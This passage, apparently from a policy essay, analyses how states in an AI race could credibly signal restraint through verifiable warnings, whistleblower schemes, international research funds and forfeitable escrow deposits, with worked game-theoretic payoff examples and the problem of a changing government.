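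It may also be hard to tell beforehand how much a method will help. Telling a model to "think step by step" helps evaluators see the most the model can do. The technique also improved models' performance on many tasks, and Bucknall and colleagues note that developers now build it into the standing instructions of some reasoning models.

#### Warnings that a rival can check

Foreign scientists who have access to an AI model can test it for dangers themselves, as well as read about them. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, suggests why this matters. It describes two competing laboratories, each with its own private system for detecting AI risks. Each laboratory decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

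Both laboratories may be so afraid of losing their place in the race that they require too high a level of risk before they act, and even compelling warnings fail to produce joint action. A laboratory can also damage trust in shared evidence by disclosing selectively to make a warning look more severe. According to the paper, a warning is most credible when the rival receiving it is nearly able to verify the evidence itself.

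The paper is about companies, but governments have the same reason for suspicion. Washington would like Beijing to slow down whether or not a danger is real, so Beijing will wonder whether an alarming American test result is exaggerated. If Chinese scientists can almost reproduce the result, Washington cannot exaggerate it much. Washington could help them do that by funding shared testing tools or supervised access to a model. A government that planned to mislead them would not want to fund either.

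Scientists who can nearly reproduce a finding about the most advanced model may also be close to reproducing the model itself. A leading state could therefore be least willing to let its rival check the warnings that matter most. Even when the rival believes a warning, the race does not always slow. In Tan's model, even a limited disaster has little effect unless it leads governments to change the payoffs, for example by making developers liable for the harm they cause.

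### Research on being believed

Before the 2024 American election, the policy researcher Miles Brundage argued in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* that this problem deserved urgent research. He calls an AI programme benign if it poses no significant danger to outsiders. Outsiders should be highly confident that its developers won't cause a catastrophe by accident or let thieves cause one, and that the developers' statements about risks and uses are complete and accurate. They should also be confident that nobody is planning to harm them, and that they would notice a change of plan early enough to respond.

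Brundage thinks this is difficult because AI has so many uses and because the information that would reassure outsiders may expose trade or military secrets. Without such signals, he expects companies and armed forces to cut corners on safety because they assume others are doing so. He would start with trial inspections of commercial systems, and he is encouraged by the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists tested whether they could detect underground nuclear explosions. He concedes that an armed force might learn how to prove its AI was benign but decide not to because it preferred to look threatening.

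An ambitious state would fund some of this research because it would want to understand its rivals better and to convince them of its own claims, preferably with signals it could fake.

An ambitious state would have more trouble with Brundage's proposal for a worldwide scheme to reward people who expose false claims. An engineer might report a secret data centre, or a laboratory that had shown its auditors the wrong model. A truthful government has little to fear from this because its engineers have no such deception to report, but a government with a hidden programme would be giving each of its engineers a reason to reveal it. The scheme might cost very little, yet an ambitious state with something to hide would refuse to let its staff take part.

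An honest government could also have doubts about a whistleblowing scheme. Brundage warns that a badly designed one could encourage people to leak sensitive technology, spread disinformation, or commit offences to report them. It could also greatly endanger whistleblowers in military programmes. An honest government might reasonably exclude its military laboratories for those reasons, even though a rival would worry about them most.

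### Money beyond the government's reach

A government can cut next year's research grants and steer this year's towards its own needs. It could give up both powers by paying into an international fund whose trustees choose the projects and publish the results.

Suppose an ambitious state spends 10 billion dollars on safety research at home and gets results worth 7 billion to it, because its own ministries choose the projects. If it pays the same 10 billion into the fund, the trustees support work on systems that nobody has built yet, and the state gets back only 2 billion. If being seen as fearful is worth 6 billion to the state, it will accept the 3 billion loss on research at home but not the 8 billion loss on the fund. A payment into the fund is therefore evidence that a state is not ambitious, while spending the same amount at home is not.

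A fearful state would lose something too, because it couldn't intervene if the trustees spent the money badly. International projects can disappoint. Bucknall and colleagues cite ITER, a fusion project in which rival powers share the costs, as an example of pooling resources, but add that it is nine years behind schedule.

The fund would not solve the problem of a very large prize. A state that expected to gain 100 billion from deceiving its rival could waste 8 billion on the payment and still come out far ahead.

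### Deposits that a state can lose

*Demonstrating Restraint*, by Patell and Guest, discusses using escrow to get around this. In escrow, an independent third party holds assets until the parties meet agreed conditions. The United States could hand over money, chips or other assets and lose them if it used powerful AI to trample an adversary. Like Quek's bomb shelters, this is a reducible cost, but it works the opposite way because the state recovers its assets by holding back.

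In the earlier game, State A lost its payment, *m*, whatever it did afterwards. If *m* is instead a deposit, A gets it back if it leaves its advantage unused, but loses it if it exploits the advantage or if State B attacks. In the earlier example, war reduced each side's payoff by 4, and dominating B was worth 5 to an aggressive A. With those values, whether an aggressive A exploits its advantage depends on the size of the deposit.

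| Deposit | Payoff from exploiting the advantage | Payoff from holding back | What an aggressive state does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0 | Exploits it |
| 6 | −1 | 0 | Holds back |
| 10 | −5 | 0 | Holds back |

Any deposit above 5 is enough to make the aggressive state hold back. Both kinds of state will pay it, because both would rather wait to get their deposit back than fight a war that costs them 4. State B therefore can't tell from the payment which kind it faces, but it no longer needs to know, because both kinds will behave in a way it can accept.

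A deposit can also reveal A's motives if an aggressive A would lose enough by leaving its advantage unused. Suppose it would lose 6, perhaps because it expects B to catch up. If it pays a deposit of 10, it will end up with −5 by exploiting its advantage or −6 by holding back. Refusing to pay and fighting would leave it with −4, so it refuses. A restrained A pays, because it expects to get all 10 back. A sunk cost of 10 could not separate the two, because a restrained A would refuse to pay it too.

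To show that it feared a catastrophe, a state could instead deposit assets that it would forfeit if it trained a model above a certain size or released one that had failed a safety test. A state that meant to hold back would expect to lose nothing. It would presumably insist on getting its deposit back if its rival started to race, since it would otherwise have to choose between losing the assets and falling behind.

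#### How long, how much and who holds it

Patell and Guest see three difficulties with an escrow. One is that if a state knows when it will recover its assets, it can wait until then and attack the next day. To prevent this, they suggest keeping American chips indefinitely in a country over which Washington has little control. American developers could use the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if Washington broke its promise. Alternatively, the third party holding the assets could return them some years after American AI reached a certain level, which would give adversaries time to catch up or negotiate.

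The second difficulty is that the deposit would have to be very large. In the earlier example, a 1% chance of dominance was worth only 20 billion dollars. But the deposit has to restrain the state after it has won the advantage, when it could take the full 2,000 billion. The deposit would have to be worth more than that to the state, and no legislature is likely to hand over so much.

Economic growth from AI could also make a deposit too small to matter. Patell and Guest speculate that a state could avoid this by letting the deposit grow with the economy, or by using assets that AI would not make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts.

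Finally, a state with overwhelming power might take its assets back. The holder could threaten to destroy them at the first sign of an attack, so the state would have to strike its adversary and the escrow at the same time. This would be harder than attacking the adversary alone, but perhaps not much harder for a state with a decisive strategic advantage. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such an arrangement today, and they are not sure it should.

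### The next government

Every calculation so far has assumed that the government paying for the signal will have the same aims when its AI becomes powerful. Those aims may change, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. Elections can bring in people with different aims, and the same people can change their minds, perhaps because dominance has come within reach.

In the earlier example, State B attacked if it thought State A was more than 20% likely to be aggressive. The same threshold applies if B is certain that A is restrained today but fears that A will become aggressive before gaining its advantage. If each American presidential election has a 10% chance of bringing an aggressive government to power, the chance that at least one does so is 19% over two elections and 27% over three. B would therefore wait if A's advantage were two elections away but attack if it were three.

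American commitments on AI policy can change quickly. Before the 2024 election, Brundage noted that Donald Trump intended to reverse President Biden's executive order requiring AI developers to report on their safety measures. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

A new government could end a research programme at the next budget and return diverted chips to training even sooner. It couldn't withdraw methods that foreign scientists had already learned, and it might be unable to recover money from an independent fund, but neither the shared methods nor the lost money would stop it from racing. A deposit that it would forfeit by racing would give it a reason to keep its predecessor's promise. That reason would be enough even for an ambitious government if the deposit were worth more than the prize, but if the deposit were worth less, the government could accept the loss and race.
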